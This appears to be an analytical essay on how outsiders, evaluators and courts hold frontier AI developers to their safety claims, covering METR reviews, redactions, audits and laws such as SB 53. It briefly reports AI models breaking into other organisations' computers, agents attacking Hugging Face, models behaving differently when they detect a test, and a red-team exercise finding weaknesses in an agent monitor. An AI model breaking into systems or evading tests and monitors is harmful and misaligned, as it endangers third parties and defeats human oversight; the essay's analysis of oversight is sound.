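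Claims about safeguards can mislead outsiders who test only the public product. Anthropic introduced models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with its models. It disclosed the gap in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone attacking the public version of Claude could have found the filters working perfectly and never learned about the gap. Most journalists covering the disclosure led with Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models.

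### System cards and tests before release

Anyone can read a system card, but the developer writes it and chooses what to include. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported that Anthropic's progress had recently accelerated to 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR later estimated 1.9 times because it also had results from unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The two figures are close, given that METR's range ran from 1.5 to 2.8. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, an argument that the unreleased models made untenable.

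Outsiders who test a model before release can make their own measurements, as METR did in 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, *Updates*). These testers still depend on the developer for some facts and usually need its permission to publish. Sato, who worked on METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5, later explained that METR had removed some excerpts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances, but said none of the removals affected METR's conclusions.

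These tests miss what happens before a release or outside the tested version. They would not have revealed the gap in the contractors' filters, for example. A model may also behave better when it can detect a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its own assessment.

Outside testers sometimes catch things that a company would rather not see. The UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 during its cybersecurity testing. But tests can also cause harm. One outside partner built all the evaluations in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A configuration error had connected the models to the real internet, though they had been told they were in a simulation.

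### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outside reviewer of a risk report examines the company's whole argument that its models are safe enough. METR has done this for Anthropic several times since a pilot in October 2025, with varying amounts of access.

| METR's review | What it saw | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on AI research by AI | The February report and some private material | The report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low |
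| 20 October 2026, on misalignment | The internal version of the August report and nothing else | The method was questionable, but the risk was low |
| 5 November 2026, on AI research by AI | A private version of the August report and extensive internal data | The risk was low, but models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

The May review had some effect. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to amend the public report, so it published an updated version of the review alongside the original. A reviewer can therefore improve a company's reasoning, at least when the company is willing to listen.

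The October review was much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto it but asked for no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. In Thezvi's summary, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that risk was low.

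Those two findings are compatible, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Anthropic's argument has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. Reviewers who had seen only the report could notice if one claim didn't follow from another, but they couldn't have known if Anthropic had left out an incident. Their agreement that the risk was low therefore depends on Anthropic having given them accurate and complete facts. The report also contains a review by Claude, but that doesn't replace a review by an outsider.

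For the November review, METR could compare the report with internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The common standard and the own-words standard give different results here. METR supported Anthropic's main conclusion about danger, but the company may have misjudged its position under its own policy. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

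Even people with deep access can disagree about whether a company has followed its policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set the threshold by comparison with AI progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR measured the acceleration against March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic had also updated the threshold by August. An auditor would first have to settle which text applied and which comparison it called for.

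### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators can ask for documents the company didn't think to give them. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes their access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

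Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Middle | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the middle tier | METR |

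Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in a few defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what the company removed. These terms are better than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI first wanted. Reuters had reported that both sought significant control over what reviewers published because they feared losing trade secrets.

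OpenAI has done less to carry out its matching pledge. In mid-October UA.News still described OpenAI's plan as a promise. A week later METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. The access was valuable, but METR had done much the same at Anthropic in March, six months before either company made its pledge.

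#### Redactions

A large assessment by METR shows how much redactions can matter. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, using data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

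According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR did publish a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

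Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said this project had begun well before the embedding programme and was separate from it.

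His second reason is a good one for anyone who thinks the race is dangerous, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, since the same redactions protect its lead. A second evaluator could read the unredacted version and say whether the missing parts change anything. Version 3.0 of the RSP provides for such a check on Risk Reports, but Williams and Freund point out that it applies only if Anthropic considers a report significantly redacted and a model is powerful enough to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields.

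#### What six people can cover

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell, whose employer sells security services, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic because banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of experience with them.

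He has a point about the volume of material. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. Six people each reading one transcript a minute, day and night, would need about 150 years to read them all. Evaluators therefore have to rely on samples or automatic searches. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts its first search had flagged. An evaluator who uses the company's model to look for that model's misbehaviour needs some way to check that the model isn't missing any.

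However, outsiders can be useful before they read anything. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins but missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed this in August while collecting transcripts for METR's investigation, and found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company might have found it eventually without METR.

### Compliance audits and the new rules

A compliance auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. The RSP already requires a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. An auditor with the company's test records could easily catch a late round of testing like the one in 2024. But the review covers procedures, so a company could pass it while following a policy that was too weak. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*,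 thezvi writes that the Trust had not done so for the August report and thinks it should at least do so next time.

Aidan Homewood and colleagues argued for such audits in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They thought reviews would make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and would give outsiders some assurance. They listed security risks, cost and damage to the company's reputation as drawbacks. They set out options, from minimal to comprehensive, for who does the review, what the reviewer sees and how much becomes public. The choice matters because a company could truthfully announce that it had passed a review in which the auditor read only documents the company had selected.

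The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four assurance levels for audits. They range from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Under this scheme, a company would have to say how thorough its audit was as well as whether it passed.

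States have also begun to write rules on audits. Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits of developers. Under California's AB 1405, auditors would enrol with a state agency that also takes complaints about them. The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for independent evaluations of its six signatories, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A legal duty to be audited would reach developers that would never invite an auditor in. It would be much less useful if it only required developers to comply with frameworks they had written themselves, since the easiest way to pass would be to promise little.

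### Staff who report breaches

Employees often know what an auditor should ask about. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the RSP, and it gives unredacted Risk Reports to staff with ordinary clearance. Sharing the reports this widely is an underrated check, because many of the people who read them might recognize a false statement. But an employee who notices one may have nobody to tell except the company.

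David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and said publicly that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz reports that he was the lead writer of the system card for Astra. His job makes his criticism more credible than most, but it was mainly about culture, which is harder to check than a missed test. He also had to leave before he spoke. OpenAI's old exit agreements let the company take back shares from critics, so speaking out could be expensive.

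California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer on another team who sees a safeguard switched off may get less protection. Private interviews could help. The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR proposed that all developers let evaluators interview staff in private, publish promptly and say what they were not allowed to see.

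### Evaluators who depend on the developer

An evaluator that upsets a company may not be given access again. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, a practice that experts told Reuters threatens independence. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) examined private firms that evaluate AI models, such as Scale AI, and argued that financial conflicts and biases can distort results even when evaluators act in good faith.

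Anthropic says its evaluators must be independent of the company, which rules out holding its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR can probably afford to lose a client, since it secured about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. But a ban on company money leaves a large gap if it does not cover the donations Anthropic's founders have promised. Evaluators may also hope to work for the company later. Requiring them to wait a year or two before taking a job there would reduce that temptation, though it might make evaluators harder to recruit.

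Personal ties are harder to deal with. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article that draws on the New York Post, points out that METR began inside an organisation led by Paul Christiano, Amodei's former housemate and colleague, and that METR has links to effective altruism, a movement in which several people at Anthropic have been active. These connections should be disclosed. METR also helped develop the idea behind the RSP, so it has some reason to want the policy to look successful.

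METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its personal ties to Anthropic. In May it said that Anthropic had not supported an important conclusion, and two weeks before the company's shares began trading, it reported that models might have crossed a warning threshold. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to do either. METR might still be slower to question assumptions it shares with the company, such as the idea that a developer can manage these risks with enough testing. Adding an evaluator with different funders and views would help more than looking for one with no connections to developers, since few people understand frontier models without having worked for or with a company that builds them.

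### Why open developers get caught more often

Suppose two developers each have ten serious safety lapses in a year. One lets in outside evaluators, who together with its own staff find six. The other lets nobody in, and reporters find one. Anyone counting known lapses will conclude that the open developer is six times worse. Even if it had only four lapses the next year, outsiders would probably hear about two or three of them, still more than they would hear about at the closed developer.

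The public knows about the gap in Anthropic's biological filters because the company disclosed it in a Risk Report. Nobody outside OpenAI or xAI can say whether either has had a similar gap, so Anthropic's is almost no evidence of whether it is more careless than its rivals. The disclosure doesn't excuse the gap, since eleven months is a long time to leave a safeguard off.

In principle, the correction is to divide the number of known lapses by the share investigators usually find. If they usually find 60%, six known lapses imply a total of ten, as does one known lapse if they usually find 10%. Investigators can estimate that share by having two teams search the same records separately. If one team finds 12 lapses and the other finds 10, with 8 on both lists, the second team caught two thirds of the lapses the first one found. If it also caught two thirds of all the lapses, there were about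 15, one more than the 14 the teams found between them. The estimate will be too low if some lapses are so well hidden that both teams tend to miss them.

If a developer keeps its records closed, outsiders cannot verify whether it has kept its commitments. A table of breaches should therefore list that developer as "unknown" rather than zero, and critics who publish such tables should say how each lapse was discovered.

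Examining several developers in the same way is better still. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part during the same month. METR studied the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start operating without permission, and said that, unless it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A finding about one of those four is much easier to interpret than a finding from a study of Anthropic alone. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that companies also agree on common methods for running public tests, citing Euro NCAP, which has published standard crash test ratings for new cars since 1997. Car makers volunteer for those tests because good ratings help them.

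AI developers have less to gain from joining a voluntary scheme, because most of the people a dangerous model might hurt are not its customers. A developer with something to hide can stay out. In his November essay, Amodei asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, along with embedded evaluators, KTVU reports. If the law applied to every large developer, a company could no longer avoid bad findings by refusing to let evaluators in.

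## How the law treats developers' own safety statements

METR sees only what a developer agrees to show it. A court or regulator can order a company to hand over documents and make its executives testify, but only if it has legal grounds. In the United States, breaking a public promise is not by itself illegal. The law holds a developer to its statements mainly when they deceive customers, mislead investors, or state the purpose of a charity or public benefit corporation. Since January 2026, California has also required the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

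### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, explained in a 1983 policy statement what it must show to prove deception:

- the company made a claim, left something out or did something else that was likely to mislead customers;
- the customers were interpreting it reasonably;
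- the point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they chose.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Customers can't sue under section 5 themselves, but most states have similar laws that their attorneys general can enforce.

Privacy policies are the closest precedent for safety frameworks. No general federal law required websites to publish one, but the FTC took action against companies that published a policy and ignored it. In 2014, for example, it accused Snapchat of telling users that their messages disappeared, even though recipients could easily save them. A rival that had never mentioned deletion would not have faced that accusation.

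The FTC has also handled a real case like Oliver Habryka's example of a website that rewrites its privacy policy. Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, promised customers it would not share their personal information. It later changed the policy and rented out information it had already collected. In 2004 the FTC called it unfair to apply the new terms to the old information. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite looks much safer legally, because the company announced it and applied it to future decisions about its models.

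The pause pledge might also fail the materiality test, because someone who pays for Claude to write code may not care whether Anthropic would stop training a later model. But a parent choosing a chatbot probably does care whether its filters for children work. Consumer law therefore covers claims about a product better than some of the promises that matter most for catastrophic risk.

#### Vague praise and specific claims

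Courts seldom punish a company for praising itself in general terms, which lawyers call puffery. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* quotes an example from the founders' letter to shareholders, which describes Anthropic as "a deeply values-driven organization", a description nobody could prove false. A company's statement that outsiders tested a model before its release, however, can be checked against the test records. Anthropic's claim in September to have some of the strongest safeguards in the industry is harder to classify, because people could compare safeguards but the company did not say by what measure.

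So a developer can call itself responsible with little legal risk, while one that gives the dates and numbers outsiders need takes on more.

#### The FTC and the states

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI developers. It was looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. An investigator would need both kinds of document to compare the companies' claims with their conduct. When the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic,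 OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

If the FTC finds deception, it will probably start with an order to stop, because it can't normally fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Breaking an order can be expensive. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

The FTC can also call a practice unfair without pointing to any promise. It must show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This standard applies to all developers, so one that never mentioned safety can violate it as easily as Anthropic can.

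State officials have gone further against OpenAI. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, State attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company about its "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and warned that it might have violated consumer protection law. Eight states sued it in October, seeking orders that would do far more than correct a misleading advertisement. According to thezvi, they want a court to block further testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, and to stop it from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that these will be aligned with human values.

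### Misleading investors

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 made its safety statements legally riskier. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a required material fact. They don't have to show that the company knew about the falsehood or omission.

Statements made elsewhere, such as in an essay or interview, come under a broader rule against fraud, Rule 10b-5. An investor who sues under it must prove more:

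- the company made a material false or misleading statement;
- it knew this or was reckless about it;
- the statement was connected with buying or selling shares;
- the investor relied on it;
- it caused the investor a financial loss.

Vague statements rarely satisfy either rule. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the insurer Cigna that was based largely on general statements about integrity and compliance.

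Silence can also be safer than partial disclosure. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a company does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements by saying nothing, though it may if it tells a half-truth. Suppose a model passes nine safety tests and badly fails a tenth. A company that publicizes only the nine could be liable, while one that mentions no tests probably wouldn't be. Section 11 reduces the advantage of silence when a company lists its shares, because the registration statement has to cover the major risks.

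Warnings usually protect a company against claims by its investors. In its filing, Anthropic states that it can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A shareholder who loses money after an accident will find it hard to argue that the company didn't disclose the risk.

But a warning can mislead people if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. A federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook on this ground in 2023. The company had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, and the investors said it already knew that one had. According to CBS News, Anthropic's filing warned that its models could gain access to other organisations' systems, which they had already done. Anthropic had announced those break-ins months earlier, so investors would struggle to show that it had hidden them.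 A developer that had kept its models' break-ins secret would have a much weaker defence.

If Anthropic's share price fell from $83 to $60 because investors discovered a serious falsehood in the registration statement, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total. The company could reduce that by showing that something else had caused part of the fall. The total assumes that Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, based on the $81.3 billion it raised and the $83 price reported in Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*.

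#### Letters before the listing

Some officials used Anthropic's warnings to argue against its IPO. On 15 October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, asked the company to delay the offering until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. He had little financial leverage. According to Reuters' *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*, only $7 million of the city pension funds' more than $325 billion in assets was exposed to Anthropic.

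Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei on 27 October, the day after Anthropic published its filing. She asked ten questions, to be answered by 3 November, according to Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026). The questions covered Anthropic's ties to partners such as Amazon and how it could justify its valuation. She also argued that recent break-ins by models from Anthropic and other developers had made it "difficult to trust existing safety tests", according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding*.

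Anthropic did not have to answer the letters, and it went public on 19 November as planned. Warren may be able to compel answers after the Democrats take control of Congress in January. In May, ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, to examine OpenAI's filings carefully when it goes public. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports that they were worried about Sam Altman's personal investments.

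### Duties to a stated purpose

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

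This balancing duty is easy to satisfy. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve the decision. The public can't sue to enforce the duty. Shareholders of a listed company can, if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the listing price, $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares.

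The legal form therefore does more to let directors sacrifice profit for safety than to make them do it. If Anthropic delays a model for safety, shareholders can't easily argue that its directors had to maximise profit. But shareholders would also find it hard to force a delay. They can't outvote the founders, who jointly control a share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to Mowshowitz.

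OpenAI has a somewhat stricter duty on paper. It restructured in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only its mission when deciding safety and security questions.

#### Musk v. OpenAI

A charity must use its money for the purpose it was set up to serve, and donors usually have to leave enforcement to the state attorney general. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, nevertheless sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024. He accused them of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations came with no such commitment (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

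Musk lost on 18 May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue. He had three years to claim breach of charitable trust and two to claim unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. An advisory jury took about 90 minutes to decide that he had missed the deadlines, and the judge agreed. Musk said he would appeal.

The court never decided whether OpenAI had made the promise or broken it, so the result doesn't support either side's account. But the case does show how a gradual retreat from a promise can protect the company that made it, because people who wait to see whether the company will return to the promise may lose the right to sue. Musk said he didn't understand the full extent of the change until 2023, but the jury found that by 2021 he had known about the conduct he complained of.

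Employees who joined a developer because of its promises have perhaps the strongest moral claim against it, but none of these laws is designed for them. They could try promissory estoppel, under which a court may enforce a clear promise that someone reasonably relied on to their detriment. Such a claim would be difficult if the developer's policy openly allowed amendments.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

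California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), those with annual revenue above $500 million must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from internal use.

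The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Unlike the deception rules, this ban applies even if a statement would not have affected any customer's choice.

It also covers promises outside the framework the law requires a company to publish. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary RSP, California could probably sue over the claim. If Anthropic admitted breaking the RSP, the state could sue only if the same conduct also violated the required framework or another law.

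A developer that breaks these rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million while the bill was moving through the legislature. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The publicity from a successful case would probably hurt a developer more than the penalty.

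New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever its developer had promised. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's. The two laws now differ mostly in enforcement. New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

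#### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In February 2026, the Midas Project, the group behind the Seoul Commitment Tracker, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as highly capable of cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Midas said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

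OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model.

That admission could help OpenAI against a charge of making misleading statements, since the company may have interpreted its own policy in good faith. But the good-faith exception covers only statements, not the separate duty to comply with a framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required on the day of the release. If companies could settle such disputes by explaining afterwards what they had meant, the duty would hardly constrain them.

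No court appears to have ruled on the complaint, and Midas can't bring the case itself. The complaint does show how closely SB 53 follows the own-words standard. OpenAI was open to the accusation because it had written the clause.

#### When silence is no longer allowed

Large developers covered by SB 53 can no longer avoid criticism by publishing nothing. When they release a new frontier model, or before, they must publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside involvement. Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card 22 days after releasing the model, a delay that would now be very hard to defend. Calling the model experimental probably wouldn't help, because the law exempts trial releases only if they are mainly for developing or evaluating a model.

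However, a developer can still write a weak framework. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that could help make biological weapons until outsiders have confirmed that its filters work. Another promises only the safeguards it considers appropriate. If both release the same model without outside tests, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. The second must still disclose to what extent it used outside evaluators, so customers and critics can see that it did less.

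A developer can also weaken its framework later. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, which could be after it has started using the new rules. Anthropic promised in 2023 to publish changes to its RSP before they took effect, which is earlier notice than the law requires.

The companies with the strongest reputations for safety don't necessarily have the strictest legal duties. In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted Meta's 2025 statement that "we will stop development" if a model reaches a critical level of risk that it can't reduce. If the framework Meta publishes under SB 53 contains that promise, California can enforce it. Meta may now have a firmer legal duty to stop than Anthropic, which has withdrawn its pledge to pause.

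### The suit against five developers

Four non-profits sued Anthropic and its main American rivals on 12 November 2026, asking a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or releasing any system more capable than their best current one. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), the non-profits argue that the companies are violating state policies on safe AI development, public nuisances and unauthorised access to computers.

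The plaintiffs mainly use the companies' own warnings to show that the companies know about the danger, and their case does not depend on broken promises. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the plaintiffs cite Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. They also cite an Anthropic filing of 10 November, two days before the lawsuit, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from a catastrophe. The same warning helps to protect Anthropic from its shareholders.

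The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Private groups can sue under this law only if the practice cost them money or property. These groups say they had to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a case doctors brought against the insurer Aetna. But a judge might hesitate to use a general business law to halt an industry. The judge would also need a way to decide whether one model was more capable than another. The companies had not commented when the groups filed the case, and it is too early to predict the outcome.

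### Whether the law is harsher on those who promise

American law is harsher on developers that make specific promises, but only under some of these rules.

| Legal route | If the developer promised nothing | If it had warned about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Deception under section 5 | The FTC has little to enforce | The warning may offset a reassuring claim |
| Unfairness claims | It is still exposed | The warning is evidence that it knew |
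| Securities law | It must still disclose major risks when it lists | The warning usually protects it |
| Public benefit duties | They apply only to companies that chose this legal form | Little effect |
| SB 53 | It must publish a framework, but may write a weak one | Little effect if the warning is honest |

Deception rules punish false assurances of safety, not the release of dangerous models. Suppose Beacon, the imaginary developer that called itself responsible, had advertised safety tests it never ran. The FTC could pursue Beacon for that claim but would have no such case against its rival Anvil, which made no safety claims, even if both had released the same dangerous model. This difference in treatment is defensible as long as other laws deal with the danger, but those laws are currently weak because neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act bans a model simply for being too dangerous.

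Using warnings as evidence is harder to justify, because it gives companies a reason to say less. A lawyer worried about the November suit would rather Amodei repeat the vague answer he gave Anderson Cooper than his earlier figure of 25%. But saying less protects a company only partly, because the plaintiffs want the same order against Meta as against Anthropic, and they can use one company's warning to argue that its competitors should have known about the danger too.

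If a company repairs a dangerous staircase after an accident, courts generally don't let the victim use the repair to prove negligence, because allowing this would discourage repairs. For a similar reason, legislators could give some protection to developers that publish honest warnings. They would have to limit it carefully, since a company that knows its product may kill people and releases it anyway shouldn't escape blame by having disclosed the risk.
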